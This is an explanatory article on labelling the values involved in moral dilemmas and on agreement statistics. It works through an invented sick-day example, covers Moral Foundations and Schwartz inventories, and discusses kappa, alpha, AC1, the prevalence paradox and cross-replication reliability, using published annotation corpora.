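# Labelling values in moral dilemmas and measuring how far annotators agree

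## What it means to label a moral conflict with values

Value annotation means reading texts and recording which values they involve. Researchers give a group of people, the annotators, the same texts, written instructions and usually a fixed list of values (the label inventory). Computer scientists use the resulting labels to train and test programs, and psychologists and political scientists use them to study how people argue in moral terms. There is no answer key, so most projects have several people label each text and then check how often their answers match (inter-annotator agreement). Agreement is often low, and how to interpret a low figure depends on which question the annotators thought they were answering.

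Some of the texts describe a moral dilemma, a situation in which each available option has a moral reason against it. For example, a friend who stayed away from work on Monday asks you to tell their employer, falsely, that they were ill. If you agree, you deceive the employer, and if you refuse, you let down a friend who may lose the job.

"Which values are at stake?" sounds like a single question, but a reader could be answering any of four.

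- **Which values are present?** Honesty and loyalty, most people would say, and probably care for someone whose wages are at risk. A few might add fairness to the colleagues who covered the shift.
- **Which option does each value support?** Honesty is a reason to refuse and loyalty a reason to lie. Care could go either way, since one reader thinks a caring friend protects the job and another thinks a caring friend does not help to hide a habit.
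- **How sharply do the values conflict?** If you can tell the employer to ask your friend directly, you give up little of either honesty or loyalty. If the employer is on the phone and wants a yes or no, you give up a good deal of one.
- **Which value should prevail?** This asks what you ought to do.

Annotators can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. Two annotators may list the same values and attach them to the same options, but still disagree about whether to lie. Others may agree that lying is the wrong choice for different reasons, one for the sake of honesty and the other for the sake of the colleagues. The label "loyalty" alone indicates only that the value is present.

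### Describing a text and judging an act

An annotator who marks whether a value is present can report either what a text expresses or what they personally find morally relevant in it. Suppose the friend posts online that real friends cover for each other. The post expresses loyalty, and an annotator who thinks loyalty is irrelevant here can still record it. Annotators for *MFTCXplain* (2025), a collection of tweets in four languages with labels for hate speech and moral content, reported what the text expresses by determining whether its author communicates a moral attitude, emotion or judgement. The crowd workers who built *NormBank* (2023), a collection of social norms, likewise recorded when people expect a behaviour in a given setting, not whether it is ethical. The two kinds of report are harder to separate in a dilemma. A bare description of the sick-day request has no author taking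 a side, so the annotator has to supply the moral interpretation.

Impersonal wording alone does not keep annotators' personal views out of their labels. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) split 60 annotators at random into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed on 73.9% of comparisons. The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines and agreed on 93.7%. The third answered the question about criteria with only a short definition and agreed on 72.5%. On Fleiss's kappa, which rescales agreement so that zero is what chance would produce, the three groups scored 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15. Without detailed guidelines, then, the impersonal question produced no more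 agreement than asking people what they felt. The task was a yes-or-no judgement about hatefulness, so we shouldn't expect guidelines to improve agreement as much when annotators choose among nineteen values. The 93.7% figure also shows only that annotators applied the guidelines alike, not that the guidelines were right.

People also answer differently when asked about facts than when asked about violations. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs and a forum's comment policy. For each item, 20 people said whether certain features were present, and 20 others, who had read the rule, said whether the item broke it. Each rule depended only on those features, so the two sets of answers should have matched. But people found violations less often than the features implied,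 by under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. Giving people in the factual condition some context did not remove the gap. Annotators may well answer "Does this involve disloyalty?" and "Would refusing be wrongly disloyal?" differently too, even if nobody misreads either question.

Some projects mix the two tasks on purpose. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) trained annotators to be consistent with one another but also encouraged them not to set aside their own beliefs just to match. The researchers were reasonably concerned that pressure to agree inflates agreement. As a result, when two of these annotators differ, it is hard to tell whether they read the comment differently or believe different things.

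Loose vocabulary makes this worse. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 of them (66.3%) did not define the terms they used. Some papers use "moral" and "ethical" interchangeably, and others do the same with "morality" and "value". The definitions that exist range from sets of principles to behavioural norms to abstract motivations. Vida and colleagues also object to papers that collect people's opinions and then have a model judge new cases, because an opinion can be widely held without being justified. They ask researchers to draw on ethical theory, name the theory they rely on, define their terms and use them consistently.

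### Two inventories of values

Of the 92 papers, 49 built on Moral Foundations Theory and six used Schwartz's theory of values. The search dates from January 2023, and several large projects using Schwartz's theory have appeared since. Both theories come from psychology and describe what people care about rather than what anyone ought to do.

According to Moral Foundations Theory, people share several kinds of moral intuition, which evolved to solve different problems of living together. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A later revision split fairness into equality, meaning similar outcomes for everyone, and proportionality, meaning reward according to merit. Each foundation has virtues and vices. Those below follow Trager and colleagues, and the last column applies them to the sick-day request.

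| Foundation | Virtues | Vices | In the sick-day request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | kindness, gentleness | meanness, violence, abuse | the friend may lose the job |
| Equality | social justice | discrimination, prejudice | nothing obvious |
| Proportionality | merit, productiveness | corruption, nepotism | pay for a day not worked |
| Loyalty | sacrifice for the group | abandonment, treason | standing by the friend |
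| Authority | leadership, respect for tradition | disorder, resentment of hierarchy | deceiving the employer |
| Purity | sanctity, cleanliness | impurity, sin | nothing obvious |

Honesty is not one of the foundations, so an annotator who thinks the lie is the whole problem has to choose another label, perhaps authority or betrayal of the employer. The Reddit annotators could also choose "thin morality", for moral judgements that do not clearly refer to any foundation. Two annotators can therefore see the same problem and choose different labels.

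Researchers also have to decide whether to label the virtue and vice sides of a value separately. In the coding guide for *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, a call to end suffering and a call to provide kindness both belong to care but express different sentiments. The corpus has ten labels for virtues and vices and an eleventh for "non-moral". Knowing the side still does not settle which option a value supports, because "betrayal" could describe either lying to the employer or refusing the friend.

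The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined values more broadly, as general goals that guide people across situations and that different people rank differently. A 1992 study gave a 56-item questionnaire to 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries and yielded ten basic values. Arranged in a circle, they are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for those close to you), tradition, conformity and security, which is next to power. Neighbouring values have compatible motivations and opposite ones conflict. For example, pursuing personal achievement conflicts with benevolence, and seeking stimulation conflicts with conformity. A refined version from 2012 has nineteen values. For example, it divides security into personal and societal security, and adds humility and face (one's public image).

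Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, stress that the circle of values is a continuum, like a colour wheel. The boundaries between neighbouring values are partly conventional. If one annotator writes "conformity", another who writes "tradition" disagrees less than one who writes "stimulation", but a measure that counts only exact matches treats both disagreements as equal.

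A particular situation can bring almost any two values into conflict. The sick-day request, for example, sets benevolence towards a friend against conformity to workplace rules, which lie close together on the circle. A situation can also set one value against itself, as when helping one friend means letting down another. The circle shows which motivations oppose each other in general, so it would be a mistake to infer the conflicts in a dilemma from the circle alone.

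*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) compares Schwartz's theory of values with Moral Foundations Theory and chooses Schwartz's for political texts. His theory covers goals beyond the explicitly moral, and the circle gives predictions that can be used to check the labels. Researchers have also tested it in over 80 countries, while the cross-cultural evidence for Moral Foundations Theory is more mixed. For dilemmas, the theory's breadth is both useful and a problem. An annotator using Schwartz's values could record hedonism because the friend enjoyed a day off, which may be the true motive but is hardly a moral reason.

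### What the annotator may answer

The answer format determines how much of a conflict the data record. The simplest format is a forced choice of one value per text, which omits half of the dilemma in the sick-day request. People also do not make this choice reliably. According to the guide in Cao and colleagues, coders generally agreed on whether moral sentiment was present but were less consistent about which foundation was dominant, so the guide recommends coding each foundation as present or absent. However, the Weibo project itself kept only the most significant label when a post had received several.

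Asking annotators for a yes or no on every value avoids that choice. Trager and colleagues used this format, and also had annotators mark whether the moral sentiment was explicit or implicit and how confident they felt. Most of the answers are "no", since few texts touch on purity or loyalty, and having so many matching "no" answers creates a separate problem for agreement statistics.

Annotators can instead name a set of values of any size. This suits the material because, as Yeste and Rosso (2026) point out in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, a sentence may express no value, one or many, often only implicitly. But sets are awkward to compare. In an example from *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), three annotators gave one tweet the sets {harm}, {care, fairness} and {harm}. The second set has no label in common with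 the other two. If harm and care are merged as two sides of one foundation, all three annotators agree on care and one adds fairness. Measuring agreement therefore requires a rule for how far apart two sets are.

Graded ratings record how strongly a text expresses a value, for instance from 0 to 6, so a faint hint of loyalty can score lower than an outright appeal to it. Marked spans tie the label to particular words. For *ValuesML*, annotators highlighted a span, assigned it one or more of the nineteen values, and noted whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained, or left that undecided. Spans could overlap, but annotators were trained to prefer the most directly expressed value when in doubt. Spans show what an annotator was reacting to, but annotators can also disagree about where a span begins and ends.

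Annotators can also label a conflict in free text, without a fixed list of values. Workers for *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) read everyday situations and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" for each, which are short judgements such as "it is rude to be selfish". They wrote 292,000 rules for about 104,000 situations, and about 260,000 of the rules were unique. A worker could say precisely what is wrong with the sick-day lie, including that it is dishonest. But exact matching doesn't work on such answers, so someone has to decide which rules mean the same thing.

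### Why two annotators differ

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers. They trace annotation problems to five sources: annotators who do not follow the instructions, instructions that leave the answer open, texts that contain too little information, dependence on personal values or beliefs, and the wrong kind of annotator for the task, such as an AI system when the aim was to collect human preferences. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) uses three sources instead (the task, the input and the annotator's attitude), and one of the schemes that *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reviews has four, including sloppy annotation as a separate category. Harvey and colleagues insist that each source needs its own remedy, which matters more than the differences between these schemes.

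Moral texts are often vague. The Weibo guide gives the example of a post that calls everything going on with abortion these days reprehensible. The post is probably about women's rights, and so fairness, if a secular liberal wrote it, but about purity if a conservative Christian did. Training can't help annotators work out who wrote it. The guide therefore recommends coding mainly what is explicit and inferring the author's intentions only on strong grounds, which reduces guessing but misses some of what people mean.

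Annotators can disagree even when the text is clear, because the categories overlap. A remark about obeying the head of one's family could count as authority or as both authority and loyalty. A better rule in the instructions can help here, as it can when the instructions don't cover a case at all. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* gives the phrase "Berlin decided" as an example of such a gap. Berlin could be labelled as a place or an organisation, so the instructions need to state which to use.

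The researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed attributed careless labelling more to fatigue and shortcuts, such as scanning for keywords, than to cheating. A tired annotator might see the word "friend" and tick loyalty.

The remaining disagreement reflects real differences in outlook. Epstein and colleagues describe a post saying that not every disability is visible. All its annotators agreed that it strongly expresses concern for equality and does not express tradition, but they split over humility without either group being mistaken. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble in judging others, and others hardly saw that in it.

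In practice, it is hard to tell whether annotators disagree because their moral outlooks differ or because they are careless. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that a model with a component for individual annotators can learn their patterns of moral labelling, so the disagreement is not all random noise. This is good evidence that annotators are consistent, but weaker evidence that their moral views differ, since someone who misunderstands the guide in the same way every time is also predictable. The study had no access to the annotators' politics or moral questionnaires, which might have separated the two explanations. A simpler check is to give the same person the same text again some weeks later. A stable answer would suggest a settled reading rather than a slip or indecision. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers reporting such a check among more than 80,000 in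 the main archive of language-technology research.

High agreement can also mislead, because annotators may share a misreading or use the same flawed list of values. If the list had no entry for honesty, for example, five people could all label the sick-day lie as a matter of authority and agree perfectly.

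## How agreement is measured and corrected for chance

The simplest annotation task asks for one yes-or-no decision per text. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, read the same 100 dilemmas and each decide whether loyalty is at stake. The numbers are invented:

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: yes** | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **Ana: no** | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| **Total** | 8 | 92 | 100 |

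Ana and Ben give the same answer on 92 dilemmas, so their observed agreement is 0.92. However, on 88 of those 92 neither of them saw any loyalty, and two people who barely read the texts could agree nearly as often by answering no almost every time. Artstein and Poesio (2008) describe a more extreme case in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. If 95% of texts belong to one category, two annotators who label at random in those proportions will match on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. Chance agreement also depends on the number of categories, since random labelling produces matches half the time with two equally common categories and a third of the time with three. Observed agreement is therefore a poor basis for comparing projects that use different texts or inventories.

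Most coefficients correct for chance with the same formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the annotators' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative number means less than chance. Observed agreement is a simple count, so the coefficients differ only in chance agreement, which researchers cannot observe and must calculate from an assumption about how people would label if their answers were unrelated.

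### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. To estimate chance agreement, it assumes that each annotator keeps their own overall rate of yes and no but answers independently of the other. Ana and Ben each say yes 8% of the time. By chance, they would both say yes on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of the dilemmas and both say no on 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464, so their chance agreement is 0.0064 + 0.8464 = 0.8528.

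kappa = (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) = 0.0672 / 0.1472 ≈ 0.46

Scott's pi, a slightly older coefficient, pools the labels and assumes that both annotators have the same rate. Ana and Ben do have the same rate, so pi is also 0.46. If Ana had said yes 12 times and Ben only 4 times, always on dilemmas that Ana had also marked yes, they would still match on 92 dilemmas and the pooled rate would still be 8%. Pi would therefore stay at 0.457, but kappa would rise to 0.468.

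Kappa gives annotators a higher score when their labelling habits differ. Artstein and Poesio explain that pi or alpha suits researchers who want to know whether other annotators would produce the same labels, because differences in habit make the labels harder to reproduce. Kappa is more useful for judging how far to trust the labels on which two particular annotators agree. If Ana marks loyalty in most dilemmas and Ben marks it in very few, the label is probably right where both apply it. In practice the gap between the coefficients is usually small, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

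Fleiss's kappa handles more than two annotators by counting the pairs that agree. If two of three annotators say yes to a dilemma, one of the three pairs agrees, so the agreement on that dilemma is 1/3. Observed agreement is the average over all dilemmas. Chance agreement is calculated from all annotators' pooled labels, so Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, despite its name. In Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment, the group that went by personal feeling had an observed agreement of 73.9% and a kappa of 0.20, which imply a chance agreement of about 67%.

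Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Ana and Ben disagree on 0.08 of the dilemmas. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 of theirs (16 yes, 184 no) differ, which is 2 × 16 × 184 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.148. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.148 ≈ 0.46. Scott's pi uses the same calculation, except that the first label is put back before the second is drawn. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) states that the two expected disagreements differ only by a factor of M/(M − 1), where M is the number of labels, here 200/199. With two annotators and unordered labels, alpha therefore approaches pi as the data grow.

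Alpha is popular because it is flexible. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, points out that Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of labels for every text, whereas alpha allows some to be missing. Alpha also works with any distance between labels. The simplest distance is 0 for a match and 1 for anything else. For ratings from 0 to 6, researchers can use the squared difference, and for Schwartz's values they could use the distance around the circle. For whole sets of labels, they can use distances such as Jaccard, MASI and Hamming.

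However, the result depends on the choice of distance. In a worked example by Artstein and Poesio, two annotators sort 100 utterances into three categories and disagree on 12. Counting half of those disagreements as near misses raises the coefficient from just under 0.80 to 0.82, past a common cut-off.

### PABAK and AC1

Prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 0.5, as if each annotator labelled every text by flipping a fair coin. Ana and Ben's observed agreement is 0.92, so their PABAK is (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84. PABAK always equals twice the observed agreement minus one, so it adds no information beyond observed agreement.

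An older coefficient called S applies the same idea to any number of categories by setting chance agreement at one divided by that number. Artstein and Poesio object that a researcher can raise S by adding categories that nobody uses. For example, if annotators choose one value per text and match 60% of the time, S is 0.50 with five values to choose from and 0.58 with nineteen, even if the annotators never use the extra fourteen.

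The statistician Kilem Gwet based AC1 on the less crude assumption that annotators are certain about some texts and guess at random between yes and no on others. Chance agreement then arises only on texts where at least one annotator guesses, and the annotators agree on half of those texts. The share of such texts is unknown, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the answers split between yes and no. If *p* is the pooled rate of yes, the estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when yes and no are equally common and falls towards 0 as one answer becomes more common. Chance agreement is half of this estimate, or 2*p*(1 − *p*). For Ana and Ben, it is 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.1472.

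AC1 = (0.92 − 0.1472) / (1 − 0.1472) = 0.7728 / 0.8528 ≈ 0.91

There is also a version for more than two categories. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that its chance agreement cannot exceed 0.5, even if some annotators label at random.

### The prevalence paradox

Suppose Ana and Ben label another 100 dilemmas in which loyalty is common. Both say yes to 46, both say no to 46, and each says yes to 4 where the other says no. Observed agreement is again 0.92. Each annotator says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 under every model.

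| Coefficient | How unrelated annotators would label | Loyalty rare: chance agreement | Loyalty rare: result | Loyalty common: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | each at their own rate | 0.853 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss's kappa | all at one pooled rate | 0.853 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | like two labels drawn from one bag | 0.852 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | by coin flip on some texts only | 0.147 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
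| PABAK | by coin flip on every text | 0.500 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The prevalence paradox is this combination of high observed agreement and low kappa when one answer is very common. Counting mismatches makes it easier to understand. Ana and Ben disagree on 8 of 100 dilemmas both when loyalty is common and when it is rare. When it is common, unrelated annotators would disagree on about 50, so Ana and Ben avoid 84% of the mismatches expected by chance. When it is rare, unrelated annotators would disagree on only about 15, so Ana and Ben avoid 46%.

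James lists alpha as only moderately sensitive to imbalanced labels and kappa as highly sensitive. That is misleading for unordered labels, since alpha and kappa differ by 0.003 in this example.

The paradox turns up regularly in real data. The annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) answered yes to one question in 11.8% of cases. Kappa for those answers was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, and both figures are consistent with an observed agreement of about 88%. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on the scores of 13 of 14 AI models for one attribute and still had a kappa of 0.00. This happens when one rater gives all 14 models the same score and the other gives one a different score, because chance agreement is then also 13/14. On another attribute the raters agreed on all 14, and the reported kappa was again 0.00. If every score was identical, the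 formula gives zero divided by zero, so kappa is undefined, not 0.00.

Artstein and Poesio think the low values are justified. Reliable annotators can tell the categories apart, but when one category is very common, annotators can agree often without being able to do so. Agreement on the rare category is therefore the better test of reliability. When a category is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's yes labels that the other annotator also gave. Ben marked 4 of the 8 dilemmas that Ana labelled as involving loyalty, a share of 0.50, and kappa is 0.46.

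### The dispute over AC1

The case for AC1 is that most matching "no" answers don't happen by chance. In a dilemma about whether to hand in a lost wallet, Ana and Ben both leave loyalty unmarked because it plainly isn't there. But kappa calculates chance agreement as if every answer might have been unrelated to the text.

AC1 is also less sensitive than kappa to a single changed answer. If Ben switches from yes to no on one dilemma where both annotators had answered yes, kappa falls from 0.46 to 0.35, while AC1 falls from 0.91 to 0.90. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations from 2022 in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. The researchers who ran them recommend AC1 for small samples with skewed labels. AC1 became popular after a clinical study that Gwet co-wrote, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*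 (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that AC1 measures something different from kappa. AC1's chance-agreement term is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the probability that two unrelated annotators disagree if both say yes at rate *p*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. In the rare-loyalty example, kappa's chance agreement of 0.8528 and AC1's of 0.1472 add up to one. As labels become more skewed, chance matches become more likely, so for a given observed agreement kappa falls, while AC1 rises.

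AC1 can therefore be high even when annotators' "yes" labels have nothing in common. If Ana and Ben each marked 8% of the dilemmas at random, they would match on about 85% of them. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.83 (and PABAK 0.71). If they each marked 8 of the 100 dilemmas with no overlap, they would still match on 84, all of them "no", with a kappa of −0.09 and an AC1 of 0.81. Vach and Gerke give a similar example in which both raters say yes 90% of the time and disagree as often as possible. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

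They also reject the claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet measured bias against a "true" value defined within the model behind AC1, so AC1 unsurprisingly came closer to it than kappa did. They leave open whether AC1 might be useful in its own right, with its own scale of interpretation.

For value annotation, Vach and Gerke have the better argument. Gwet is right that many matching "no" answers are real judgements, but we can't tell which ones from the labels. A tired annotator who skips the loyalty box leaves the same "no" as a careful one who considered it. Researchers usually ask about loyalty to find the dilemmas that involve it, and Ana and Ben do badly at that. This depends on the task, though. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers who tick possible defects on an aircraft checklist, where confirming that a defect is absent is much of the job.

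It helps to report agreement on yes and no separately, because no coefficient can determine which kind of agreement matters. When loyalty was rare, the other annotator matched 8 of the 16 yes labels (50%) and 176 of the 184 no labels (96%). When it was common, both figures were 92%. Menzner and Leidner recommend looking at these figures alongside the overall coefficient. They also recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting it with observed agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. Otherwise, researchers may be tempted to compute several coefficients and publish the highest.

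### How precise the figure is

Ana and Ben labelled 100 dilemmas, but researchers usually want to know how well such labelling works on a much larger collection. Another 100 dilemmas would have given a somewhat different kappa. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range, using a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For kappa, a formula gives the interval when the sample is large. For alpha, Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping, in which a computer draws 100 dilemmas at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates alpha. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

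For the collection in which loyalty is common, the large-sample formula gives an interval for kappa of roughly 0.73 to 0.95. When loyalty is rare, the interval is 0.14 to 0.77, which is so wide that it is almost useless. Both collections have the same number of dilemmas, but in the second only 12 received a yes from any annotator, and kappa depends heavily on those 12.

Artstein and Poesio cite a rule from Krippendorff that each category should occur often enough in the sample to yield at least five matches by chance. If two annotators each mark loyalty in 8% of dilemmas, they will both mark it by chance in an average of 0.64 dilemmas per 100, so they would have to label about 780 to expect five matches.

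Some papers report only that agreement was significantly better than chance. This is not very informative, because people who have read the same instructions will nearly always beat chance. An interval is more useful. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single annotator's grades was 0.571, with an interval from 0.535 to 0.604. Grading more texts would probably not raise alpha to 0.667, the lowest value that content analysts traditionally accept.

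### What counts as good agreement

The most common verbal scale for describing kappa values comes from Landis and Koch (1977), *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data*, a statistics paper that used clinical diagnosis as its example. They called a kappa up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They admitted the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but offered them as a useful guide.

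The cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.8 come from content analysis, in which researchers code texts to draw conclusions from them. In 1980 Krippendorff suggested relying on values above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996) brought kappa and these cut-offs into language research. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff proposed the lower limit very cautiously and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

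The two conventions conflict. A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" under one but supports only tentative conclusions under the other. Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.46 is "moderate" under the first and too low to use under the second. Its confidence interval runs from "slight" to "substantial" on the first convention's scale.

Researchers also apply the verbal scale to AC1, although Vach and Gerke say they should not. In *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a second annotator rechecked quality-control decisions about video data. Most of the decisions were "acceptable". The paper reports AC1 values from 0.782 to 0.947, classes them as substantial to near-perfect on the Landis and Koch scale, and concludes that the decisions are highly reliable. For the surgical videos, observed agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782. If the decisions were yes-or-no, these figures imply a kappa of only about 0.2, on the border between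 "slight" and "fair".

Fixed cut-offs work badly for subjective tasks, even with the right coefficient. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, point out that the older standards come from work in which pairs of graduate students labelled balanced sets of texts using detailed guidelines. Crowd workers differ much more in culture and training, many tasks are ambiguous, and the categories of interest are often rare. Typical coefficients are 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online comments are toxic and 0.3 to 0.5 for judging user satisfaction. Even a well-run project on such a topic may fall short of 0.667. Wong and colleagues worry that people respond by not reporting agreement at all.

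They suggest comparing a project with a repetition of itself instead of with a universal scale. A second group of annotators labels the same items, and researchers then calculate three things:

- the kappa within each group;
- a "cross-kappa", which compares each label from one group with each label from the other;
- a normalised version, which divides the cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two groups' own kappas. This estimates how similar the groups' average judgements would be without the noise inside each group.

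Wong and colleagues tried this on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Crowd workers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur made the judgements using the same clips and form.

| Emotion | Cities compared | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
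| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

By the usual cut-offs, agreement is too low for awe and acceptable for contentment in Kuala Lumpur, but comparing cities suggests a different conclusion. People find awe hard to recognise, yet workers in Mexico City and Budapest seem to see it in roughly the same faces. Workers in Mexico City agree among themselves about contentment, as do workers in Kuala Lumpur, but the two groups do not agree with each other at all. Someone who collected labels only in Kuala Lumpur would have had no reason to suspect this.

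The kappa for "contemplation" was 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur and 0.05 in Mexico City. A confidence interval would not have revealed this difference, because the usual methods for calculating one allow for a different sample of items but not for different annotators.

The method requires paying to have at least some items labelled twice, and its normalised values are unstable when agreement within the groups is low. For awe, a change of 0.02 in the cross-kappa would move the normalised figure by about 0.17. Wong and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for these measures and left them to future work. Still, the comparison seems well suited to moral values, since there is good reason to expect people in different places to read a conflict differently.

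### Why agreement does not show validity

Labels are reliable if other annotators following the same procedure would reproduce them, and valid if they capture what the researchers meant to measure. The workers in Kuala Lumpur labelled contentment fairly reliably, but their agreement can't show whether the people in the videos were content.

Even reliability requires annotators to work independently from written instructions. If Ana and Ben discuss hard cases as they go, their agreement partly reflects those conversations, which other annotators would not have had. Experts who have worked together for years may similarly agree out of shared habit rather than because the guide is clear.

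Agreement is also a poor guide to how well a program will learn from the labels. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations in which programs could still learn from very noisy labels as long as the errors were random. Labels with much higher agreement caused problems when the remaining disagreements followed a pattern, because the programs learned that pattern too. If Ben always marks loyalty when a text mentions a family, a program trained on his labels will probably do the same.

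Researchers need evidence other than the coefficient to show that labels are valid. James advises them to publish examples of ambiguous cases and to compare the labels with an external reference. For value labels, the reference could be Schwartz's circle. Researchers could check whether labels of speeches or posts by the same person follow its pattern, but they cannot do this with a single dilemma.

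## Trained students labelling moral foundations in tweets and Reddit comments

Students made many thousands of decisions like Ana and Ben's when they labelled two public collections of social media posts. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues published 35,108 labelled tweets in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* in 2020. Trager and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, released 16,123 labelled comments from 12 subreddits (forums on Reddit) in 2022 and published a revised paper in 2026. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet and comment.

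The tweets cover seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, and a set of tweets containing offensive language. Few describe a dilemma. The annotators recorded which moral concerns each author expressed, so their labels show which values are present but not what anyone should do.

One of the subreddits, r/AmItheAsshole, comes closer to dilemmas. Users describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong, and others comment with their verdicts. However, the annotators saw only the comment, not the post it answered. If someone had posted the sick-day request, annotators would probably label "he'd do the same for you" as loyalty, but they would find "you don't owe him anything" hard to label without knowing who "him" was.

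Moral language is rare even on heated topics, so Hoover and colleagues used a program to find tweets likely to contain it. For each topic, the program scored tweets by how closely their wording resembled each of ten virtues and vices. The researchers took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each virtue and vice, plus 500 with scores near zero. Their agreement figures therefore come from tweets chosen partly because the wording looked moral, and ordinary tweets would have even fewer moral labels.

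### The coding manuals and the training

The Twitter guide has four steps. The annotator decides whether the tweet has any moral content, labels the foundation that fits best, adds any others that fit, and notes anything odd about the tweet. Cao and colleagues' guide for Weibo repeats much of the Twitter guide, including the ambiguous post about abortion.

A list of typical words for each virtue and vice helps with some decisions. "Honesty" appears under fairness and "dishonest" under its vice, cheating, so an annotator could label the sick-day lie as cheating even though honesty is not a foundation. Betrayal and subversion, the vice opposed to authority, are harder to tell apart. An employee who lies to their employer could be betraying their group, which counts as betrayal, or their role, which counts as subversion.

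The guide also covers hard cases, such as a tweet that threatens to "murder" a dog for being too cute, which mentions harm but does not express it. A mention of prayer may belong to purity, and a prayer for someone's wellbeing may also belong to care. Annotators may tick both, but the guide calls for "some degree of conservatism" to avoid inflating a label's frequency. It does not specify how much, so each annotator has to set their own threshold.

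The "thin morality" category in the Reddit manual suits a comment that calls someone's behaviour wrong without giving a reason. Under the Twitter guide, an annotator would have to guess at a foundation or record no moral content. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MFRC*, the released data include the annotator, the label and the confidence rating, so other researchers can check whether annotators disagreed mainly when they were unsure.

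Trager and colleagues trained 27 students for two months and kept five. Agreement among those five is weaker evidence that other people could reproduce the labels, because the other 22 had the same training and might have labelled differently. Hoover and colleagues report 13 annotators for the Twitter corpus, but *Learning Moral Diversity* counts 23 in the same corpus.

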